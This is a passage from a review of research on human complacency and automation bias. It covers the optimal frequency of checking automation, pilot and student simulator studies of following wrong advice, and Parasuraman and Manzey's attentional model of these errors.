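The table uses c = 1 and L = 800, and compares a machine that fails once every 100 hours on average with one that fails once every 10,000.

| | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
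| Average delay in noticing a failure | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Average cost of each failure | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total cost per hour, including checks | 4 | 0.40 |

The second machine is a hundred times more reliable, and the total cost is ten times lower. But when it fails, the person takes ten times as long to notice, and the failure does ten times as much damage. An investigator would then find that nobody had checked the machine for hours, which would look like complacency even though the person was following the best possible policy.

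The same formula can identify poor checking. Checking the more reliable machine every 20 hours gives a total of 0.85 per hour, about twice the minimum. Checking it every half-hour gives 2.02, about five times the minimum, and someone who still does so is sceptical in Moray's sense. Checking twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total by only 25%, so it would be unreasonable to call someone complacent for checking slightly less often than the optimum, even if researchers could calculate it exactly.

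A harder problem is that the person may not know r. A record of 1,000 hours without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.003 per hour. At that rate, the best interval between checks would be about 55 minutes, not five hours. Overestimating reliability also costs more than underestimating it. Checking the less reliable machine every five hours would cost 20.2 per hour instead of 4, while checking the more reliable one every half-hour would cost 2.02 instead of 0.40. A person who is unsure of a machine's reliability therefore has good reason to check it more often than its record suggests.

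### When a failure has a deadline

The example assumes that noticing a failure late is better than never noticing it, but in aviation, noticing late is sometimes too late to help. Eastern 401 probably crashed within five minutes of losing altitude hold, so a check every five hours would have been useless. A deadline for noticing the failure changes the calculation of how much checking is enough, and may also change how reliability affects the answer.

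Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each strategy and found that the best one was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict the formula above, in which more reliable automation always means longer intervals between checks.

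A deadline can produce such a result, though it may not be the reason for theirs. In the 1993 task, a person had ten seconds to catch a fault. Someone who looked every ten seconds and always recognised a fault would catch them all, so looking more often would gain nothing. Looking half as often would halve both the effort and the number of faults caught. Any lower rate reduces both in the same proportion, so it is best to look every ten seconds if catching the faults is worth that effort, and otherwise not to look at all.

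Looking every ten seconds takes 30 looks for each failure caught if there are two failures every ten minutes, and about nine if there are seven. So if catching a failure is worth more than 30 looks, the best interval is ten seconds at both levels of reliability. If it is worth between nine and 30 looks, it is best to check the less reliable automation every ten seconds and ignore the more reliable one. Whether a participant who ignored the gauges was complacent therefore depends on how much a missed fault mattered, which in a laboratory depends only on the instructions and the participant.

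Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to earlier experimental data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently but improved over time. They considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency. It is good evidence against the idea that people grow increasingly relaxed as they get used to reliable automation. It is weaker evidence against complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey define it, because people can improve and still check less than they should.

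### The reply from Parasuraman and Manzey

Parasuraman and Manzey accept Moray's central point that researchers cannot call people complacent without a standard for checking that does not depend on whether those people caught the failure. They reply that later experiments on decision aids provide one. When an aid diagnoses a fault, researchers can list every reading a person would need to confirm the diagnosis, then record which ones the person looks at before accepting it.

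Measuring what people check is better than counting the failures they miss, because it lets researchers identify people who accept the aid's correct advice without looking at anything. It also lets them distinguish people who follow bad advice after looking at every relevant parameter from people who look at none, who clearly have a different problem.

Checking everything may not be the best policy. Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 100 times, a full check takes one minute, and acting on wrong advice wastes 30 minutes. Checking every time takes 60 seconds per decision but saves an average of only 18, so it is better to accept the advice unchecked. If wrong advice wastes five hours, a full check saves an average of three minutes and is worthwhile. Even then, some of the readings in a check may add little. If the first reading exposes nine out of ten wrong diagnoses, the others are worth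 taking only if catching the tenth justifies the extra time.

A standard of checking everything also leaves almost no room for scepticism, because people can exceed it only by looking at the same parameter twice. Anyone who checks less counts as complacent, even if Moray would call their checking eutactic. The standard is fairest when the experimenters tell people to verify every diagnosis fully, or when an error would be so serious that a full check is obviously worth the time. Otherwise, it measures how complete people's checking is, but not whether they checked too little.

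### Whose costs count?

Even a correct calculation gives different answers for different people, because c and L depend on whose effort and losses are counted. In the paper on complacency that Aerossurance summarises, Gemma Innes-Jones describes an operator who weighs the lower workload of monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. The operator benefits directly from the lower workload, but much of the harm from a failure may fall on others.

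In the worked example, suppose that an unnoticed failure costs the operator 800 an hour but costs everyone affected 80,000 an hour. For the more reliable machine, the best interval between checks is five hours for the operator but 30 minutes for everyone affected. An operator who checks every five hours is eutactic (checking at the optimal rate) if only the operator's costs count, but complacent if everyone's do. The gap between the two intervals should be narrower for pilots, who are aboard the aircraft, than for someone supervising a machine from a distance.

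An airline has its own costs, including delays, fuel and wages, so it could want more or less checking than its pilots do. Passengers do none of the work, but even a passenger who cared only about safety would not want unlimited checking of any one system, because a pilot who constantly watches one display has less attention for the others.

Airlines usually set a rule for how much monitoring they expect, as Eastern did, so that crews know in advance. But if the rule ignores the limits on visual monitoring that Bainbridge described, even a conscientious crew will eventually break it.

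## Experiments on following automated advice

A pilot supervising an autopilot has to notice when it fails, while someone using a decision aid has to decide whether to accept what it reports or recommends. A wrong diagnosis looks the same on the screen as a right one, so watching the aid more closely doesn't help, and the person has to check the diagnosis against information from another source.

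In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the problem automation bias, which they defined as using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. People who rely on an aid this way can miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it (an omission error) or follow advice that is wrong (a commission error). Omission errors are much like the missed failures in the monitoring experiments, so we can learn more from commission errors about what is specific to advice.

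Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes. People try to save mental effort, and accepting a recommendation is easier than working through the evidence. They also treat the aid as an authority because they assume its analysis is better than their own. Finally, they feel less responsible for a job they share with a person or a machine. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object in groups of three as they did alone.

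### Pilots and computer recommendations

Wiener and Curry had imagined a computer that could either list possible airports for a diverted flight or recommend one. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested a similar difference in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. The simplest version let pilots sketch routes and showed them the consequences, while the most automated also proposed a route without being asked. Pilots who received a proposed route explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a poor route.

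The pilots could have found a better route by exploring further, but the tool did not contradict any of their instruments. Mosier, Palmer and Degani studied a more direct conflict in *Electronic Checklists* (1992). In a simulated flight, crews had two damaged engines and had to decide which to shut down. An electronic checklist pointed to one engine, while the engine instruments showed that the other was in worse condition. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist who made the same mistake.

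The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crews. The percentages could come from two groups of four, with three crews making the mistake in one group and one in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With the same percentages, the probability falls to about 13% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of twelve. Studies like this one are often small because full flight simulators and professional crews are expensive.

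In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested some two dozen airline pilots, also individually, on a simulator with modern electronic displays. During the simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to carry out or report something, and once gave a false warning of an engine fire. Omission error rates reached 55%, and more experienced pilots were more prone to these errors. Every pilot shut down the engine after the false warning, although no other instrument showed signs of a fire.

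A unanimous result is informative even in a small group. If all 25 pilots in a group do something, the true rate among such pilots is probably above 86%. It is less clear that the pilots were wrong. An airliner can fly on one engine, but a real fire could destroy the whole aircraft, so a pilot might sensibly shut down the engine without waiting for more evidence. The crew of the DC-9 at Denver faced a similar choice when they abandoned their takeoff after a false stall warning.

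The pilots' later accounts are stronger evidence of bias, because caution can explain shutting down an engine on a single warning but not remembering signs that did not exist. When they described their decisions, 67% recalled at least one sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" the signs they would have expected to see.

This false memory also affects the evidence from accident investigations, because a pilot who sincerely reports having checked the instruments may be describing what they would have shown if the aid had been right. A false memory might explain why the *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer testified that his two position readings had roughly agreed, though he could also have been mistaken for another reason or protecting himself.

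### Correct advice and wrong advice about ice

Studies that test people only on wrong advice can make a useful aid look harmful. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, measured both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the wings or the tail. Wing and tail icing require nearly opposite responses, so the right response to one can make the other worse.

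Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that also showed how to respond. Pilots with either aid handled the icing better than those without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Many followed the inaccurate information even though the aircraft's feel and handling contradicted it.

Wrong information did the most harm when the aid told pilots what to do. A display that only names a problem leaves the pilot to choose a response, and thinking about that choice gives the pilot another chance to notice that something doesn't fit. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that such displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With nine pilots in each group, their study is weaker evidence for how much the type of display matters than for the finding that wrong advice can leave people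 worse off than no advice.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a larger comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), which Skitka's NASA report describes in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button whenever they passed a point on a map, and pressed others when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond.

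The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the map and gauges were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which to believe.

| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
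| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students whose data Skitka analysed followed all six, and only one followed none. The students without the aid received no wrong instructions, but their totals imply that they responded correctly to nearly all of the same six events.

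Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the disparity a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. The aid raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, an aid like this would increase the total number of correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five.

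That threshold treats every error as equally serious, which is reasonable for button presses but not for aviation. If the events the aid got wrong were ten times as important as the others, it would have to fail on fewer than about one in 40 events to be worth having. The aid in the experiment failed on one in eight, which easily meets the first threshold but not the second.

### Evidence for the three proposed causes

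The students' answers to a questionnaire after the experiment give some evidence about why they relied on the aid. Those who thought the aid made their responses more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and followed more wrong instructions (.59). So did those who said it had let them off-load responsibility (.44 and .66). These results fit two of Mosier and Skitka's causes, the aid's authority and shared responsibility.

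But the correlations may be weak evidence about causes. A student who had stopped watching the gauges would naturally agree afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges. The statement may have described what the student did rather than a belief that led them to do it. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to vary how responsible people feel before the task begins.

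There was less evidence that the students relied on the aid to save effort. Those with the aid found the experiment as difficult as the others did, reported trying as hard, and were no better with the joystick. Any attention they saved by not checking the gauges did not noticeably improve the rest of their work. Still, people may save effort without noticing it, and the questionnaire asked about the whole session rather than individual decisions.

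On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for each was 94%. Students who thought more of its instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones, so opinions of the aid made some difference. But the group as a whole underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it can't explain their errors.

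### Counting what people check

The cockpit studies show that people follow wrong advice, but not whether they looked at the evidence against it first. A research group in Berlin that included Dietrich Manzey, who wrote the 2010 review with Parasuraman, designed a simulation that could record this. It represents a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. A red light then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair.

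An automated aid diagnoses each fault. The operator can verify the diagnosis by examining tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, but each of these is hidden until a mouse click reveals it for ten seconds. The computer records each click, so the researchers know what every operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. Operators also have to divide their attention, because they must write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

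Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, and more complicated ones three or four. The most complicated required two readings and two actions, such as adjusting the system to see how it responded, because two different faults could produce the same readings. The verification score was the share of these steps each participant completed. This standard is fairer because the researchers had explicitly told participants to check every diagnosis.

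In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours and then worked through five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups each had a different aid during the middle three blocks. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions needed, and the third carried out the actions itself once the user confirmed. All three aids were right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

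While the aid was working properly, participants who had one made an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks. Over time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complicated. Those with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip steps for the complicated faults, mainly the actions needed to test the diagnosis.

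Despite all this checking, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly. The three aids had similar results, with six, seven and five out of 14 people accepting the wrong diagnosis. Sarter and Schroeder found instead that a display recommending actions did more harm, but the groups in both studies were too small to establish whether the level of automation matters.

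Participants with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, when the aid was right, compared with 91% for those without one. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the right one, an aid like these would increase the total number of correct diagnoses if it was right more than about 79% of the time. The experiment with gauges and a map implied a similar threshold, about 80%, though both figures depend on people behaving the same way when the aid is wrong more often.

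### Three routes to a commission error

A person who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have taken it in and believed the aid anyway. An accident investigator who has only the final decision can't tell which of these happened. The Berlin records at least show whether a person opened the readings that contradicted the aid.

The experiment with the three aids can be compared with two others. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed data from 23 students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), studied 88.

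| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Had opened only some of the necessary readings | Had opened all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 14 | About 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Of the 46 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis, about 19 had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Failing to look is therefore a common cause of commission errors, but many occurred even though people had looked. That proportion varied widely between the experiments, and the share of people who made the error at all ranged from 13% to 74%. Any single figure for how often people follow wrong advice would therefore be misleading, even for one simulation with similar students.

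Failing to check the readings mattered most in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. While the aid was right, participants opened only about 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49%, compared with 89% for those who caught it. This difference existed before the aid made a wrong diagnosis, so it was not simply a response to an unusual fault. It is good evidence that people who habitually check less are more likely to follow bad advice.

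In the experiment with three aids, people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. But those who rejected it spent much longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they saw that something did not fit, while those who accepted it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the people who missed the error were looking without seeing, like the people in the monitoring experiments who missed a gauge superimposed on their joystick task.

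Another explanation is that these people read the numbers correctly but did not understand them. This seems unlikely for most of them, since nearly everyone in the group without an aid worked out the same fault from the same readings. But the time spent on a reading can't show what a person was thinking. Someone might notice a contradiction, decide at once that the aid must be right, and move on just as quickly.

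Reichenbach and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as people had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Of the five who had opened everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not recall the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, even though the computer showed that he had opened both. The fifth correctly reported all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain why he had ignored it.

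By comparison, only four of the 77 people who had rejected the diagnosis failed to recall what they had checked. The contrast suggests that the people who erred had not taken in the readings at the time. But people who notice a contradiction have a reason to remember it, so some difference in recall would be expected anyway. The three who remembered a normal flow might also have seen the low one and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, as the pilots did with the signs of fire. Asking them immediately made this less likely but did not rule it out.

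Experiments with written scenarios also provide evidence that people rarely discount what they have seen. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft after a loud bang. The flight computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, given different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Sixty-nine other students showed no overall preference in a similar scenario about a car.

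Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other information, not because they see it and dismiss it. The scenarios support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Students received both pieces of evidence and were told exactly how far to trust each, so they could not fail to look, and taking in the evidence required little more than reading a sentence. Some students also consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, a difference that the averages concealed.

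An employer's rule that people who use an aid must open every relevant reading would not have helped the 11 participants who opened everything in the experiment with three aids. Asking them to write down a reading before they saw the diagnosis might have made the contradiction easier to notice.

### Letting people experience failures in training

In all these experiments, the Berlin researchers warned participants that the aid could fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether letting people experience failures works better than a warning alone. They warned all 24 participants, but half also met some wrong diagnoses during training. In the later test, this half checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. Five of the 24 participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers did not think the training would be enough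 to prevent errors completely.

Bahner and colleagues then tested a different kind of failure. During training, the aid correctly diagnosed every fault it reported, but for half the participants it failed to report two of ten faults. The experimenter made sure these participants learned about both. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the participants who had only received a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. The groups were tiny (the percentages match eight people out of ten and two out of 11), but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

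People who had learned that the aid could miss faults looked at the system more often when no alarm was on, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more closely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, most people in both groups followed it. The earlier experiment had found the reverse. Experience with wrong diagnoses did not make people check more while the aid was silent.

This makes sense if people judge each function of an aid separately. A navigation system with poor traffic reports may still have excellent maps, and it would be wasteful to distrust both equally. But a training programme then has to include every important kind of failure, and as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can foresee them all.

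Explaining the problem to people may also help a little. In a study of 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and explained omission and commission errors to a third group as well. On average, these groups followed 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of six wrong instructions. Only the explanation made a significant difference, and it had no effect on omission errors.

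Training considerably reduced some errors in these experiments, at least for the rest of a session, but people in every trained group still made errors. The conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore right only if "prevent" means "eliminate". None of these experiments tested people weeks or months later, when an airline would still need the training to work.

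### The first failure

If one bad experience changes how people check an aid, they should handle its first failure worse than later ones. Among the participants who had only been warned about missed faults, 80% failed to notice the first fault the aid missed, but only 22% failed to notice the second, about half an hour or less later. That was almost the same rate as in the group that had experienced failures in training. Training with failures may therefore work by letting people experience the first failure where it can do no harm.

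Reichenbach and colleagues examined the same effect with wrong diagnoses. All 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and half had also received one at the beginning. Nine of the 44 participants seeing their first wrong diagnosis accepted it (20%), compared with two of the 44 seeing their second (5%). The difference is only just statistically significant, and moving one person from one group to the other would make it doubtful.

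The experiment also tested whether a longer run of correct advice makes people more complacent. Participants received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after the short run and three of 22 after the long one. If anything, this is the opposite of what the researchers expected. Whether the aid had ever failed seemed to matter more, within a two-hour session, than how long it had worked.

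An early failure by the aid sharply reduced people's trust, which returned to its original level after about 20 correct diagnoses. But these people went on checking an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen a failure. This adds to the doubts that trust explains how much people check, since they can come to trust an aid again without going back to checking it less.

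Even where there is a first-failure effect, people may still cope badly with later failures. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave people aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time, so everyone met many failures. Correct advice improved decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than those people made unaided, especially when the aid recommended a single best choice. Because this harm was averaged over repeated failures, the first surprise alone is unlikely to explain it.

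Some of the disagreement about the effect may arise because a first failure can take different forms. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Christopher Wickens and colleagues compared two forms in a process control simulation. After several trials with perfect advice, one group received no advice and another received wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

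Wickens and colleagues took the smaller effect of missing advice as a measure of complacency and the larger effect of wrong advice as a measure of automation bias. The comparison is useful because both groups had the same good experience with the aid before it failed unexpectedly. But people could see that the advice was missing, whereas the pilots of Eastern 401 and the students whose aid failed to report a fault had no such obvious sign of failure. The result shows that people cope better when an aid openly gives no answer than when it gives a wrong one. It does not show that failing to notice a silent failure is less dangerous than following bad advice.

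## Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account

Many people in the experiments, whether they missed failures or followed wrong advice, did not take in evidence that was available to them. Parasuraman and Manzey built a general explanation on this similarity in their 2010 *Human Factors* article, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They noted that researchers had usually considered complacency and automation bias separately, and argued that the two overlap because attention is central to both.

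### From a tendency to an error

The explanation has four steps:

1. The properties of the automated system, the person's own characteristics and their past experience set their complacency potential, which is a tendency to attend less closely to that system.
2. The person's workload and current state determine whether the tendency turns into reduced attention.
3. Reduced attention lowers situation awareness, which is the person's grasp of what is happening and what it means.
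4. If the automation fails while awareness is low, the person may miss the failure or follow wrong advice. If it works, nothing happens.

The distinction between the tendency and the behaviour explains why people in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when the engine gauges were their only task. They may have been as inclined to relax as anyone else, but nothing competed for their attention. The distinction also explains why a questionnaire about attitudes to automation might predict poor monitoring only when people are busy.

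Reduced attention includes both looking less often and looking without taking in what is there. The model therefore applies to the air traffic controllers who looked at the radar too little and to the students who opened every reading but could not recall it correctly.

The last step fits awkwardly with Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition, which requires complacency to have an observable effect on the system's performance. In the model, a person can pay too little attention for months without any such effect. Under the definition, that person becomes complacent only when the automation fails, although their behaviour has not changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people check and studying the lapse itself.

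### Two feedback loops

The outcome of the last step also changes a person's complacency potential, the tendency at the first step. It rises when they check less and nothing goes wrong, a process called "learned carelessness", and falls when they experience a failure.

Suppose an operator uses an aid that diagnoses faults in a chemical plant. At first she has a 90% chance of fully checking each diagnosis (the numbers are invented). Each time a diagnosis causes no trouble, that chance falls by 1% of its current value. After 50 such diagnoses it is 54%, and after 100 it is 33%. She skipped a few checks when she was busy, no harm followed, and skipping the next one became easier, but she never decided to stop checking.

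The 101st diagnosis is wrong, and there is a two-in-three chance that she accepts it without a full check. If the repair visibly fails, her chance of checking might return to 90%, and would fall back to 33% after another 100 correct diagnoses. If nobody traces the trouble to the aid, she counts the wrong diagnosis as another success and continues to check less. Her return to checking therefore depends on failures she recognises, and she is least likely to recognise one when she has stopped checking.

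The relative strength of the loops also matters. If a recognised failure raised her chance of checking to only 60%, that chance would fall to 22% by the time the next failure came, 100 diagnoses later.

A person who was simply learning how reliable the aid was would behave similarly. One common rule, which assumes at first that every failure rate is equally likely, puts the chance of an error at about 1% after 100 correct diagnoses. One wrong diagnosis roughly doubles that estimate. A sensible person would check less as the estimate fell and more when it rose, so observing both loops would not show that anyone was careless.

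### What the model leaves out

The model does not cover people who take in contradictory evidence and follow the aid anyway, as one participant in the Berlin experiments did. He had paid attention, so his error was in how he weighed the evidence.

The attentional account also leaves out people who do not know enough to check. A new operator might look carefully at the nitrogen flow without knowing its normal value. The 747 pilots who looked at a mode display but did not work out what it meant may belong in this group, though some may have known what the mode did and not thought about it at the time.

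These limits keep the explanation from covering every error that involves automation, but they could also make it hard to disprove. If a study finds that attentive people still follow wrong advice, a defender can always reply that those people discounted the evidence or did not understand it. To test the explanation fairly, researchers have to measure attention and knowledge separately from the error, for example by tracking people's eyes and testing whether they can interpret the readings.

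### How much was known in 2010

The evidence was much better for some parts of the model than for others.

| Proposed link | Evidence by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Other tasks reduce monitoring | Strong. People missed many failures with three tasks and very few with one. |
| Constant reliability makes people miss more failures | Strong. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 result. |
| Less attention leads to errors | Fairly good. Controllers who missed a conflict had looked less at the radar, and students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened fewer readings. |
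| Experiencing a failure increases checking | Fairly good, but only within a session. |
| Uneventful use reduces checking | Mixed. Monitoring got worse over Bailey's sessions but improved over time in the data that Bagheri and Jamieson analysed. |
| Trust reduces checking | Mixed. Bailey found a link, but Bagheri and Jamieson found only a weak one. |
| Personal characteristics raise complacency potential | Weak. It came mainly from a correlation in half of one sample and from Prinzel's implausibly large effect of self-confidence. |

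Nobody had measured the relative strength of the two loops. The role of situation awareness was also partly inferred. Researchers knew that people who looked less made more errors, but had seldom shown that looking less led to errors by reducing awareness.

The findings that workload reduces monitoring and that skipped checks lead to commission errors came from different people doing different tasks, so together they do not prove the whole sequence from attitudes and experience through checking to errors. A full test would track all of these in the same people, with enough failures to analyse.

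### Complacency without trust

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky had already offered a simpler explanation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). They observed that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of it. They built a computer simulation of an operator using a connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience.

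Such a network can become complacent without representing trust. When a person works by hand, they press a key each time they see a gauge drift, which strengthens the connection between the sight and the key press. When automation corrects the gauge, the person sees the same drift but takes no action. After enough repetitions, they learn to do nothing when the gauge drifts, and may still do nothing when the automation fails to correct it.

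The simulation reproduced four known results: the basic decline in monitoring, the effects of varying reliability and of task complexity, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The last result is the most useful for comparing explanations. During ten minutes of manual work, operators practice responding to the gauge but learn nothing new about how often the automation fails, so a well-founded trust in it should not change. If they then monitor better, learning explains the improvement more simply than trust does.

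Attention could also explain why manual work helps, because it gets people back into the habit of looking at the gauge. Recording their eye movements would help distinguish the explanations. If people have stopped looking, that fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, but if they look at a drifting gauge and do nothing, that could fit either explanation.

Reproducing known results is also an easier test than predicting new ones, because a modeller can adjust a network until it fits. Even so, the simulation shows that a decline in monitoring need not start with a belief about the machine. This makes the weak correlations between trust and monitoring less surprising. Parasuraman and Manzey's model would need little change if trust turned out to be mostly a by-product of experience.

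### Testing the loops

The Berlin experiment with 88 participants tested both loops within two hours. The results gave some support to the loop driven by failure but none to learned carelessness, since a longer run of correct advice did not lead to more errors.

The feedback loop in which uneventful use reduces checking may take longer than two hours to develop. An airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. To test this, researchers could record what control room operators check over several months, then insert a harmless wrong diagnosis after uneventful runs of different lengths. If checking did not decline over the longer runs, that would be strong evidence against learned carelessness.

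*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014) describes an experiment on what happens just after an automated aid first fails. Participants learned to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that helped them diagnose and manage faults. Some received instructions designed to make them feel more engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, the aid failed just as another fault occurred, and it failed again shortly afterwards.

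The aid's first failure significantly impaired people's diagnosis and management of the fault, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Trying harder may therefore not protect people much from an unexpected failure. But people who have relied on an aid also lose practice at working without it, so an attentive person could notice the failure at once and still manage the fault badly.

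The evidence that automation draws attention away is less consistent in driving than the model might suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, did a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not. The model predicts some disagreement, since drivers with nothing else to do have less reason to look away. However, this can explain a study's result only if the study recorded the drivers' other tasks.

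### Does more automation make failures worse?

A higher level of automation is one of the system properties that should raise complacency potential. If it does, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more of the work. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

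Degree of automation depends on which stages of the work a machine takes over and how much it does within each stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system might highlight a patient's abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. Each added function raises the degree of automation, as does replacing a list of possible treatments with a single recommendation.

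More automation should help more when it works and hurt more when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because Wickens compares it to a tree that falls harder the taller it is.

Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the rankings with the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

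| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The benefit when automation works is well supported, since only one of the 16 experiments had a result in the opposite direction. The harm when automation fails is less certain, because it was statistically significant in a test for harm alone but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a test for either harm or benefit.

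The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −.90. Only two of the six measured that performance, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the boundary's effect, though it is a good reason to test the boundary elsewhere. The researchers suggested that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and recommended keeping them involved in such choices wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

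Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke apply the idea to AI advice in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They argue that systems meant to support a decision often unintentionally automate it by replacing the person's own analysis, and that the person may then become a passive supervisor. Like the proposed boundary, their argument is a reason to look at which part of the thinking an aid takes over.

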